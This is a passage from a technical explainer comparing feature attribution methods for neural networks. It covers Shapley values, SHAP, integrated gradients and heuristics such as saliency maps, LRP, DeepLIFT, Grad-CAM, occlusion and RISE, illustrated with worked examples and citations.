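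Both answers satisfy completeness and their own method's symmetry axiom. For integrated gradients, the axiom applies only if the two features have equal values, and here they are 1 and 3. The Shapley calculation uses the function's values at only four points, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$. The output is 0 at the first three, so $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable players and must get equal shares.

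The Shapley answer reflects that the output needs both features, because returning either to 0 would eliminate it. The answer from integrated gradients reflects that $a$ is the bottleneck, because only the growth in $a$ raises the output when both features grow in proportion. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) identifies axioms that separate the two methods. Both satisfy linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and affine scale invariance, but only Shapley values with a single baseline satisfy demand monotonicity. Under this axiom, if the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its attribution. If $a$ rises from 1 to 4 in the example above, the output rises from 1 to 3, but integrated gradients lowers $a$'s attribution from 1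 to 0 because $b$ is now the smaller number. The Shapley value of $a$ rises from ½ to 1½.

Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality instead. For $(a + b)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, with a zero baseline, it gives 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs. The Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi claim that each method is the only one that satisfies its set of axioms. But their proof draws on cost sharing, so it seems to need non-decreasing positivity as well, for the reason Lundstrom and colleagues gave.

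### SHAP and its missing axiom

Lundberg and Lee noticed that several existing methods, LIME among them, produce explanations of the same form:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They found that only Shapley values satisfy three properties for $\phi_i$, and called these attributions SHAP values, for Shapley additive explanations. The first property, local accuracy, is another name for completeness. The second, missingness, requires features absent from the input being explained to get zero attribution. The third, consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group as before.

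As stated, this theorem is false. Lundberg and Lee adapted it from a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, but dropped Young's symmetry axiom because they thought consistency implied it. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample based on the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with all three features equal to 1. Suppose a method always adds the features in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ instead of averaging over all orders. With a zero baseline, the output stays at 0 until $x_3$ is added, so $x_3$ gets 1 and the others get 0. The method has all three properties, but its attributions differ from the Shapley values, which are ⅓ each.

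*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a full proof that the theorem holds once the symmetry axiom is restored. The theorem applies to exact Shapley values under one fixed rule for missing features, but SHAP software usually reports estimates.

### Estimating the values

The exact formula needs the model's output for all $2^n$ groups of features, which is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. For images, one way to stay below this limit is to treat blocks of pixels as single features. Van Batenburg divides a photograph of 65,536 pixels into four blocks and blacks out the blocks that are not in the group being evaluated. This leaves 16 images to evaluate, but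 every pixel in a block gets the same score.

The simplest way to approximate Shapley values is to draw some random feature orders and average each feature's contributions across them. The estimate is right on average, but Ancona and colleagues note that it can take thousands of model evaluations. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single order takes 10,000 evaluations for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

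In the $\min(a, b)$ example, each order gives all the credit to one feature, so a sample of ten orders gives each feature exactly ½ only about a quarter of the time. The other samples break symmetry but still satisfy completeness, because the contributions in any one order add up to the total change in output. Checking the total therefore cannot detect this sampling error, although it helps to detect errors in integrated gradients.

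KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, turns the problem into a regression. It chooses $\phi$ to make $g$ match the value function as closely as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_{S} w(S) \Big( v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n - |S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty group and the full group, which forces an exact match on both and so guarantees completeness. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley values are the unique solution when the regression includes every group, but including every group saves no computation. Fitting only a sample of groups reduces the computation but gives only an estimate. Ancona and colleagues add that KernelSHAP uses the lasso, a regression technique that penalises large coefficients, and that this biases the results.

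Other approximations exploit the structure of the model. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values one layer at a time and combines them as though they obeyed the chain rule, which they generally don't. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, for the product of three features, Deep SHAP's attributions are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network computes $(x_1 x_2) x_3$, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$. Deep SHAP therefore violates symmetry and implementation invariance, although exact Shapley values satisfy both.

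Ancona and colleagues' own method avoids that shortcut. For each group size, it estimates how much adding a feature to a random group of that size would change the network's output, on average. It does this by passing means and variances through the network instead of single inputs, then averages the estimates over all group sizes. The number of evaluations grows polynomially with the number of features, and in their tests the results were closer to the true Shapley values than those of earlier methods.

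SHAP's approximation errors can be large enough to change how features are ranked. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's scores with exact Shapley values on Boolean classifiers whose structure makes exact calculation feasible. The scores essentially never matched, and the feature rankings almost never did.

### What counts as a missing feature

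The value function says what the model outputs when only some of the features are present. For an input $x$, three definitions are common:

- The single-baseline version gives missing features their baseline values, so $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features.
- The interventional version replaces missing features with values from a background dataset and averages the outputs, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
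- The conditional version averages the output over inputs that share the values of the features present, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

The value of the empty group is now usually nonzero, and the attributions add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that the interventional attributions are the single-baseline attributions averaged over the background data. Sarpong and Commey write that the interventional and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent.

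An extreme case of dependence shows how far apart they can be. Suppose $f(a, b) = a$, so the model ignores $b$, but $b$ always equals $a$ in the data. Both are 0 in half of cases and 1 in the other half. For the input $(1, 1)$, the value functions and attributions are:

| Features present | Single baseline $(0, 0)$ | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| $a$ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
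| $b$ only | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to $a$** | 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| **Attribution to $b$** | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

In the conditional version, $b$ gets half the credit although the model never uses it, because knowing that $b$ is 1 reveals that $a$ is 1. The interventional version gives $b$ no credit, but to find the value of $a$ alone, it has to evaluate the model at $(1, 0)$, an input that cannot occur. The single-baseline version also evaluates the model at this input.

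Giving credit to $b$ doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem. The dummy axiom applies to players who add nothing to the value function, and in the conditional version $b$ does add something. Sundararajan and Najmi object more generally that the axioms then hold for $v$, whereas users want them to hold for $f$. They worry that an auditor checking whether a lending model uses a forbidden feature will see a large attribution and wrongly conclude that it does. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) recounts that researchers treated the interventional version as a convenient approximation to the conditional one until 2020, when Janzing and colleagues, like Sundararajan and Najmi, argued that it may be the better choice because it always gives unused features zero.

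Someone who wants to know what information reaches the model could still prefer the conditional version. If a lender's model uses postcodes and not ethnicity, but postcodes reveal ethnicity, an auditor may want ethnicity to receive some of the attribution. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite earlier work on auditing that takes this view.

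The conditional version is also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi tested it on a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also got non-zero attributions. A worse problem arises if each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data. Conditioning on any one measurement then leaves only that patient, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Averaging over orders gives all ten features equal attributions, whatever the model does with them. Averaging over patients with similar measurements helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the measurements have to be.

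Sundararajan and Najmi also say that the conditional version violates linearity, but their example relies on changing the set of players. They compute attributions for $y^2$ with only $y$ as a feature, for $x$ with only $x$, and for $y^2 + x$ with both. If both features are players for all three functions, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to the 13.25 it gets from $y^2 + x$.

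Users may not know which version they have. Kumar and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function, while KernelSHAP estimates the interventional one because it draws the missing features without regard to those present. The interventional version also has variants, because missing features can be drawn together from real cases or separately. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. They find that the average output is 0.5 if the features are drawn together and 0.25 if they are drawn separately. Since the output at $(1, 1)$ is 1, the attributions must add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

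A single baseline at least makes the comparison explicit. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with a baseline of the same age, so that all the attribution goes to features the applicant can change.

### Copies, products and advice

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional values a "catch-22". They argue that interventional values depend on the model's output for off-distribution inputs, where training has not determined its behavior. For example, if a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing that feature alone almost always creates an impossible input. They cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP uses, and so looked fair in KernelSHAP's explanations.

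Against the conditional version, they object that adding a copy of a feature can change the attributions of the others. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For $f = ab$ at $(1, 1)$, knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0 and knowing both raises it to 1, so each gets ½. Now add a feature $c$ that always equals $b$. The expected output rises to 1 once $a$ and either $b$ or $c$ are known, so $a$ gets the credit unless it is added before both. The attributions become ⅔ for $a$ and ⅙ each for $b$ and $c$, so $b$ and $c$ together get less than $b$ did alone. If $b$ were a protected characteristic and $c$ an innocuous proxy, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could reach different results.

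One remedy is asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Beyond Shapley* (2026), which develops faster ways to compute them, describes them as a weighted average over orders of arrival. If $b$ determines $c$, every order that puts $c$ before $b$ gets zero weight. If $b$ is known to be a copy of $a$, this gives $a$ all the credit in the model that ignores $b$, without using impossible inputs.

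The drawbacks are that symmetry no longer holds and the user has to know which feature determines which. Kumar and colleagues consider this dependence on prior knowledge a serious limitation. They accept that the remedy would restore the original attributions in a case like $f = ab$ with a copy, but whether it does depends on how the orders are weighted. If the three orders with $b$ before $c$ count equally, $c$ gets 0 but $a$ still gets ⅔. The attribution to $a$ returns to ½ only if the order that starts with $a$ carries half of the total weight.

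Kumar and colleagues also criticise additivity, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms. In a product of independent features that each average zero, all features get equal attributions whatever their values. At $(10, 0.1)$, where the product is 1, each gets ½. Kumar and colleagues find this uninformative, though it is arguably correct, because the expected output falls to zero if either feature is unknown. Rejecting additivity would not avoid the result, because the same Shapley values follow from completeness, symmetry and consistency by Young's theorem.

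In their last example, a model scores people with $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ averages 0 and has variance 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, and $x$ gets an attribution of 2. This person might conclude that raising $x$ further would help, but 2 is the highest possible score and any change in $x$ would lower it. The attribution correctly compares the person with the average, but it doesn't show how changing $x$ would affect their score.

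### Relevant features with a score of zero

Huang and Marques-Silva raised a more fundamental objection, which applies even when Shapley values are computed exactly and features are independent. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They found classifiers in which relevant features had Shapley values of zero and irrelevant features had nonzero values. The first examples were Boolean functions, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends them to any number of variables.

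Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a model of two features:

| | $b = 0$ | $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0$ | −½ | 1½ |
| $a = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1. Fixing $a$ at 1 guarantees this, so $a$ is relevant and $b$ is not. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is ¾. Knowing only $a$ changes the expected output to 1, knowing only $b$ changes it to 1¼, and knowing both gives 1. So $a$ contributes ¼ when added first and −¼ when added second, which gives it a Shapley value of 0. Feature $b$ contributes ½ when added first and 0 when added second, so its Shapley value is ¼. Létoffé and colleagues describe similar examples with continuous functions, so this mismatch between relevance and Shapley values doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

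The Shapley value of $a$ is zero because it averages $a$'s attributions over the four possible baselines, and two real effects cancel. Relative to $(0, 0)$, $a$ gets ½ and $b$ gets 1. Relative to $(0, 1)$, $a$ gets −½ and $b$ gets 0. Both get zero relative to the other two baselines. Reporting the spread across baselines would reveal the two effects of $a$, but $b$ would still outrank $a$ relative to $(0, 0)$.

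An obvious reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. The Shapley value explains why the output differs from the average, and $b$ does affect the output when $a$ is 0, whereas relevance concerns what would keep this particular output in place. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate this reply and argue that irrelevant features should still get no importance. They support this by proving that a feature appears in some minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction if and only if it is relevant. But because the two conditions are equivalent, the proof is not independent evidence that importance should mean relevance. Their examples do show that a feature with a Shapley value of zero cannot always be ignored.

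The critics have changed their diagnosis. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula and changes only the value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) identifies the original value function as the sole cause of the problem. The corrected function sets $v(S)$ to 1 if $S$ is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Feature $a$ in the example then gets 1 and $b$ gets 0. In general, a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

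This correction removes much of what made the original attributions useful. The scores always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't show how much a feature raised or lowered the output. They are not linear in the model either. For models with numerical outputs, the user must also choose how large a change counts as a different prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, with SHAP on eleven datasets. They measured how similarly the two tools ranked the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, so the results are more mixed than their conclusion that there was essentially no correlation. We should also expect tools that use different value functions to disagree, and their disagreement doesn't show which ranking is better.

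For complex models, nuSHAP cannot check every possible input, so it treats a set of features as sufficient if no input in a sample has the same values for those features but a different prediction. This brings back the problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found in sparse data. If each feature value of the explained input is unique in the sample, every feature counts as sufficient by itself, and all features get the same score.

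## How do the heuristic methods work?

Heuristic methods start from a computation that seems likely to pick out the important features, such as taking the gradient or covering up part of an image. Many of them require much less computation than integrated gradients or Shapley values, but each can violate at least one of the axioms.

A single network unit is enough to show many of the differences:

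$$h(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

The unit adds its two inputs and a constant bias of −1, then turns a negative result into zero. Its output is 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ and 1 at the input $(1, 1)$, so a complete attribution has to add up to 1. Integrated gradients gives each input ½, because the output rises only along the second half of the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value also gives each ½, because it averages over both orders of changing the inputs from 0 to 1, and the input changed second gets all the credit. Several heuristic methods give each input 1, which adds up to twice the output.

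### Gradient maps

The simplest heuristic uses the gradient by itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned from linear models, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the slopes at the image. A colour image has three values per pixel, so they took the largest of the three slopes, ignoring signs:

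$$M_p = \max_{c} \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{p,c}} \right|$$

Here $p$ is a pixel and $c$ is red, green or blue. The result is a saliency map, in which a high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object.

They tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They treated the top 5% of pixels in each map as part of the object and the bottom 30% as background, then used colour to fill in the rest. Their error rate was 46.4%, although they had trained the network only to name objects. The winner, which trained on locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but this doesn't show which pixels the network relied on, since a network can also use the background.

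For $h$, both slopes at $(1, 1)$ are 1, so the saliency map is $(1, 1)$. Saliency maps break completeness because slopes are rates of change, which need not add up to the total change in the output. They also break the sensitivity axiom wherever the function is flat. Ignoring the signs of the slopes breaks linearity too. The input $a$ has a saliency of 1 in both the model $a$ and the model $-a$, but a saliency of 0 in their sum, which is zero everywhere.

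The signs of the slopes are hard to interpret. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note that a dark ball on a bright background may have negative slopes, while a bright ball on a dark background has positive ones. They got clearer maps for photographs by ignoring signs, but kept them for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. They also capped values at about the 99th percentile, because a few very steep pixels could otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

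Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model without a constant term, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each feature's exact contribution relative to a baseline of zero. Ancona and colleagues note that this method was first proposed to sharpen attribution maps. Smilkov and colleagues agree that the maps look sharper, but warn that some of the sharpness may come from the image. An edge between black and white in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none there.

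Gradient times input gives $(1, 1)$ for $h$. These attributions sum to more than the output because the bias, which contributes −1 to the sum inside the unit, gets no attribution. The excess is largest relative to the output when the unit has just become active. At $(0.51, 0.51)$ the output of $h$ is 0.02, but gradient times input gives each feature 0.51. Slightly below $(0.5, 0.5)$ it gives each feature 0.

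Shrikumar and colleagues saw the effects of such jumps in a network trained on artificial DNA sequences, some of which contained short patterns that particular proteins bind to. The scores from gradient times input rose suddenly once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern closely enough, then differed little between good matches and better ones. As a result, some weak matches received scores that were far too high.

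SmoothGrad tackles another problem, which is that gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved gradually from one image to another that looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The slopes for a single pixel nevertheless changed substantially. They therefore proposed averaging the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

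$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference.

Averaging turns the jump in $h$ into a gradual rise. At $(0.51, 0.51)$ with noise of 0.15, about 54% of the copies switch the unit on, so SmoothGrad gives slopes of about 0.54 instead of 1. At $(1, 1)$ nearly every copy switches it on, so the result is still $(1, 1)$. Saturation also remains a problem. For the earlier example $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, noise of 0.3 moves fewer than one copy in 2,000 out of the flat region.

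Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad's averaged gradient is the exact gradient of the network's output averaged over the noise, so SmoothGrad explains a blurred version of the network. This no longer holds if the user removes the gradients' signs before averaging. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that the noise pushes some copies of the input outside the valid range, and attributes part of the remaining speckle to those copies.

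The evidence for SmoothGrad was mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found its maps consistently more coherent than those of integrated gradients or the plain gradient. They called a map coherent if its highlights fell on the object rather than the background, which is a test of plausibility. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network decides, in which case smoothing would hide real information about the network.

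### Changing the backward pass

Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing a signal from the output back to the input, one layer at a time. Each connection multiplies the signal by its weight, and a ReLU lets the signal through only if the unit was active. Several heuristics also pass a signal back layer by layer, but they change these rules.

Guided backpropagation grew out of the deconvnet, a tool that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used to reconstruct the image pattern that excites a given unit. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so they removed negative values from the reconstruction at every layer. If $z$ is the number that entered a ReLU on the way forward and $R$ is the signal reaching it on the way back, the rules are:

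| Method | The ReLU passes $R$ on if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $z > 0$ |
| Deconvnet | $R > 0$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $z > 0$ and $R > 0$ |

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy et al., 2014) introduced guided backpropagation to study a network without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. The deconvnet uses the recorded positions of those largest values to place its reconstruction, so in a network without such layers it has less information about where to place it. Guided backpropagation instead uses information about which ReLUs were active.

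Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, but it often failed on images with uniform backgrounds and was the worst at separating two objects in one picture. In Shrikumar and colleagues' DNA experiment, multiplying guided backpropagation's output by the input gave positive scores to one protein's pattern when the prediction was for another protein.

Discarding negative signals removes evidence against a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with the function $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(a) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(b))$. At $(a, b) = (3, 1)$ the output is 1, and reducing $b$ to 0 would raise it to 2. The signal that reaches $\text{ReLU}(b)$ is negative, so guided backpropagation discards it and assigns $b$ an attribution of zero, which violates the sensitivity axiom.

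Guided backpropagation also violates the dummy axiom. Suppose two units both compute $\text{ReLU}(b)$, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. The output is always 0, but when $b$ is positive, guided backpropagation keeps the positive signal, drops the negative one and gives $b$ a score of 1. It would give $b$ a score of 0 in a network that ignored $b$ and always output 0, so it violates implementation invariance as well. For $h$, no signal is negative, and guided backpropagation gives $(1, 1)$, the same as the gradient. Its maps also change surprisingly little when the network's weights are randomised, a failure discussed later.

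Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes back shares of the output instead of slopes. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. The rationale is conservation: if no relevance appears or disappears along the way, the shares that reach the input add up to the output. Under the most common version, the epsilon rule, unit $i$ receives

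$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{s_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(s_j)}\, r_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $b_j$ is the bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

In $h$, each input contributes 1 to a sum of $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. Each therefore receives all of the relevance, and the attribution is $(1, 1)$. The bias receives the remaining −1. The rule therefore conserves relevance overall, but the features' shares don't add up to the output.

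Ancona and colleagues analyse this formula, but Sarpong and Commey give a version of LRP without the bias in the denominator. In that version, each input of $h$ contributes 1 out of 2 and receives ½. For the two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used to criticise DeepLIFT, LRP gives $(3, -1)$ for both if the denominator includes the bias. If it doesn't, LRP gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for one network and $(2, -1)$ for the other. In these examples, each version of LRP satisfies only one of the two axioms, implementation invariance or completeness.

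Omitting the bias doesn't always preserve completeness either. In $\text{ReLU}(a - b + 1)$ at $(1, 1)$, the contributions of $a$ and $b$ cancel, so the denominator is zero. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, both versions assign zero to $x$ because the inner unit is off and passes nothing back.

The epsilon rule also works badly with some other types of unit. A sigmoid, for instance, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and outputs ½ when its input is 0. If its input is 0.01, the ratio of output to input is about 50, although the slope is only ¼. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful attributions with such units, and suspected that these large ratios were the cause.

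Users can choose other rules, such as one that amplifies positive contributions, and can apply different rules to different layers. Sarpong and Commey report that such mixtures have been more faithful in tests than any single rule. But because the rules can vary, a reader can't tell from the name "LRP" which computation produced the map. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) point out in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that rule-based methods also have the practical drawback of needing separate code for every type of network component.

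DeepLIFT divides up the change from a baseline instead of the output itself. It first runs the network on the baseline and records the value of every unit. Its rescale rule then uses the ratio described earlier, called a multiplier, in place of each slope:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{y - y'}{z - z'}$$

Here $z$ and $y$ are the component's input and output, and $z'$ and $y'$ are their values at the baseline. The multipliers combine with the weights as slopes do in backpropagation, and the method then multiplies each result by the feature's distance from the baseline.

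In $h$, the sum inside the unit rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½ and the attribution is $(½, ½)$. At $(0.51, 0.51)$, where gradient times input gave 0.51 to each feature, DeepLIFT gives 0.01 to each, which add up to the output of 0.02. It also gives $x$ the full credit of 1 in $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. However, DeepLIFT does not satisfy implementation invariance, as explained earlier.

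The rescale rule can hide the role of a feature whose effect cancels another's. For $\min(a, b)$, written as $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, it gives $(1, 0)$ at $(1, 3)$, the same as integrated gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading because the output depends on both features. Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, separates the positive part of a unit's input change, $\Delta z^+$, from the negative part, $\Delta z^-$. It calculates the effect of the positive part both before and after adding the negative part, and averages the two:

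$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(z' + \Delta z^+) - g(z')\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(z' + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - g(z' + \Delta z^-)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the component's function, and the formula for $\Delta y^-$ swaps the signs. In the example, $g$ is the ReLU, $a$ adds 1 to its input and $b$ subtracts 3. The positive part has an average effect of $½(1 - 0) + ½(0 - 0) = ½$, and the negative part has an average effect of −½. The output subtracts the ReLU, so $a$ receives $1 - ½ = ½$ and $b$ receives ½. These are the Shapley values, because each half of the formula corresponds to one order of adding the two parts.

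RevealCancel also has a drawback. When a unit stays off because its input is only noise, RevealCancel may still give that noise credit, whereas the rescale rule gives it none. Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy results on DNA by using the rescale rule in the convolutional layers, which detect patterns, and RevealCancel in the layer after them. On handwritten digits, however, the rescale rule made results worse. They had no general principle for choosing between the two.

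### Weighting feature maps

Grad-CAM is designed for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. Each layer of such a network applies a set of filters to the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. In the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, early filters responded to edges and colours, and later ones to dogs' faces or whole keyboards. The last convolutional layer detects fairly meaningful patterns and still records roughly where they occur, so it is a natural place to look for an explanation.

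Grad-CAM first averages the slope of the class score over all $Z$ positions in each feature map $A^k$, which gives the map a single weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and turns negative totals into zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how strongly pattern $k$ supports the class, and $A^k$ shows where that pattern is. Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

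The resulting heatmap is smooth and concentrated on a few regions, but coarse. Zeiler and Fergus' network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 256 maps of 6 by 6 positions before its final layers, so a heatmap made from those maps has 36 cells, each about 37 pixels wide. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the heatmap by the result of guided backpropagation, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that it therefore misses negative evidence, as guided backpropagation does.

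Averaging the slopes is harmless if the network itself averages each feature map and then takes a weighted sum. The slope is then the same at every position in a map, and the totals before the final ReLU add up to the class score minus the bias. In other networks, averaging can lose information. Suppose a single feature map has values 2 and 1 at its two positions, and the score is the first value minus the second. The slopes are 1 and −1, so their average is 0 and the heatmap is blank, although the score is 1. The variant HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own slope, which gives 2 and −1.

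Grad-CAM assigns scores to regions of an internal layer, so it cannot be applied to $h$, which has no feature maps. It violates completeness because of the averaging and the final ReLU, and it violates sensitivity wherever the slopes are zero. Sarpong and Commey also note that implementation invariance depends on the layer, because two networks can compute the same scores from different feature maps and so get different heatmaps.

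### Removing parts of the input

Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Since they use only the model's outputs, they work on any model and give the same attributions for networks that compute the same function.

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion to test whether a network recognised objects or only their surroundings. They slid a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". For a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to the text on the car, but covering the wheel changed the prediction more than covering the text did. A feature can therefore be strongly active even if the prediction doesn't depend on it.

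The simplest version of occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

For $h$, replacing either input with 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives $(1, 1)$. These scores are a poor division of the output, but each correctly measures how much the output falls when that feature is removed and the other stays. The scores should not be added, because removing both features still reduces the output by only 1.

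Gradient times input and LRP match this answer at $(1, 1)$ because the output falls linearly as one input goes from 1 to 0. In general, they do not measure the effect of removing a feature. At $(0.51, 0.51)$, removing a feature lowers the output by 0.02. Occlusion gives 0.02, while the other two methods give 0.51.

Occlusion overshoots when features need each other, but it can also undershoot when they can replace each other. In the earlier example where either of two inputs is enough to keep the output at its maximum, both get 0. Of the axioms listed earlier, this version breaks only completeness. It satisfies sensitivity, for example, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, occlusion gives that feature the whole change in output.

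Ancona and colleagues found a similar contrast on an image of a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients had the larger effect. They concluded that occlusion is better at describing features in isolation, and integrated gradients at capturing the effect of many features together. They also found that the map depends on the size of the grey patch. In their photograph, it focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. A patch of any size also creates an off-distribution input, so the grey square itself may cause part of the drop in the score.

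RISE hides many features at once. It creates $N$ random masks, in which each feature stays visible with probability $p$, and runs the model on each masked input $x_m$. A feature's score is the model's average output when that feature is visible:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{Np} \sum_{m} f(x_m)\, m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if mask $m$ leaves feature $i$ visible and 0 otherwise. The idea is that an important region tends to be visible when the model's output is high. In $h$, when $a$ is visible, the output is 1 if $b$ is also visible and 0 otherwise, so the score of $a$ is $p$. With half the features visible, RISE gives $(½, ½)$, but with 80% visible it gives $(0.8, 0.8)$.

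RISE breaks the dummy axiom as well as completeness. A third input that $h$ ignored would score ¼ when $p = ½$, because $a$ and $b$ are both visible in a quarter of the masks. It would still rank below $a$ and $b$, so the scores are good enough for a heatmap, but they don't measure how much each feature contributed.

When each altered copy of the input keeps some features and replaces the others, LIME chooses its linear model $g$ to minimise

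$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

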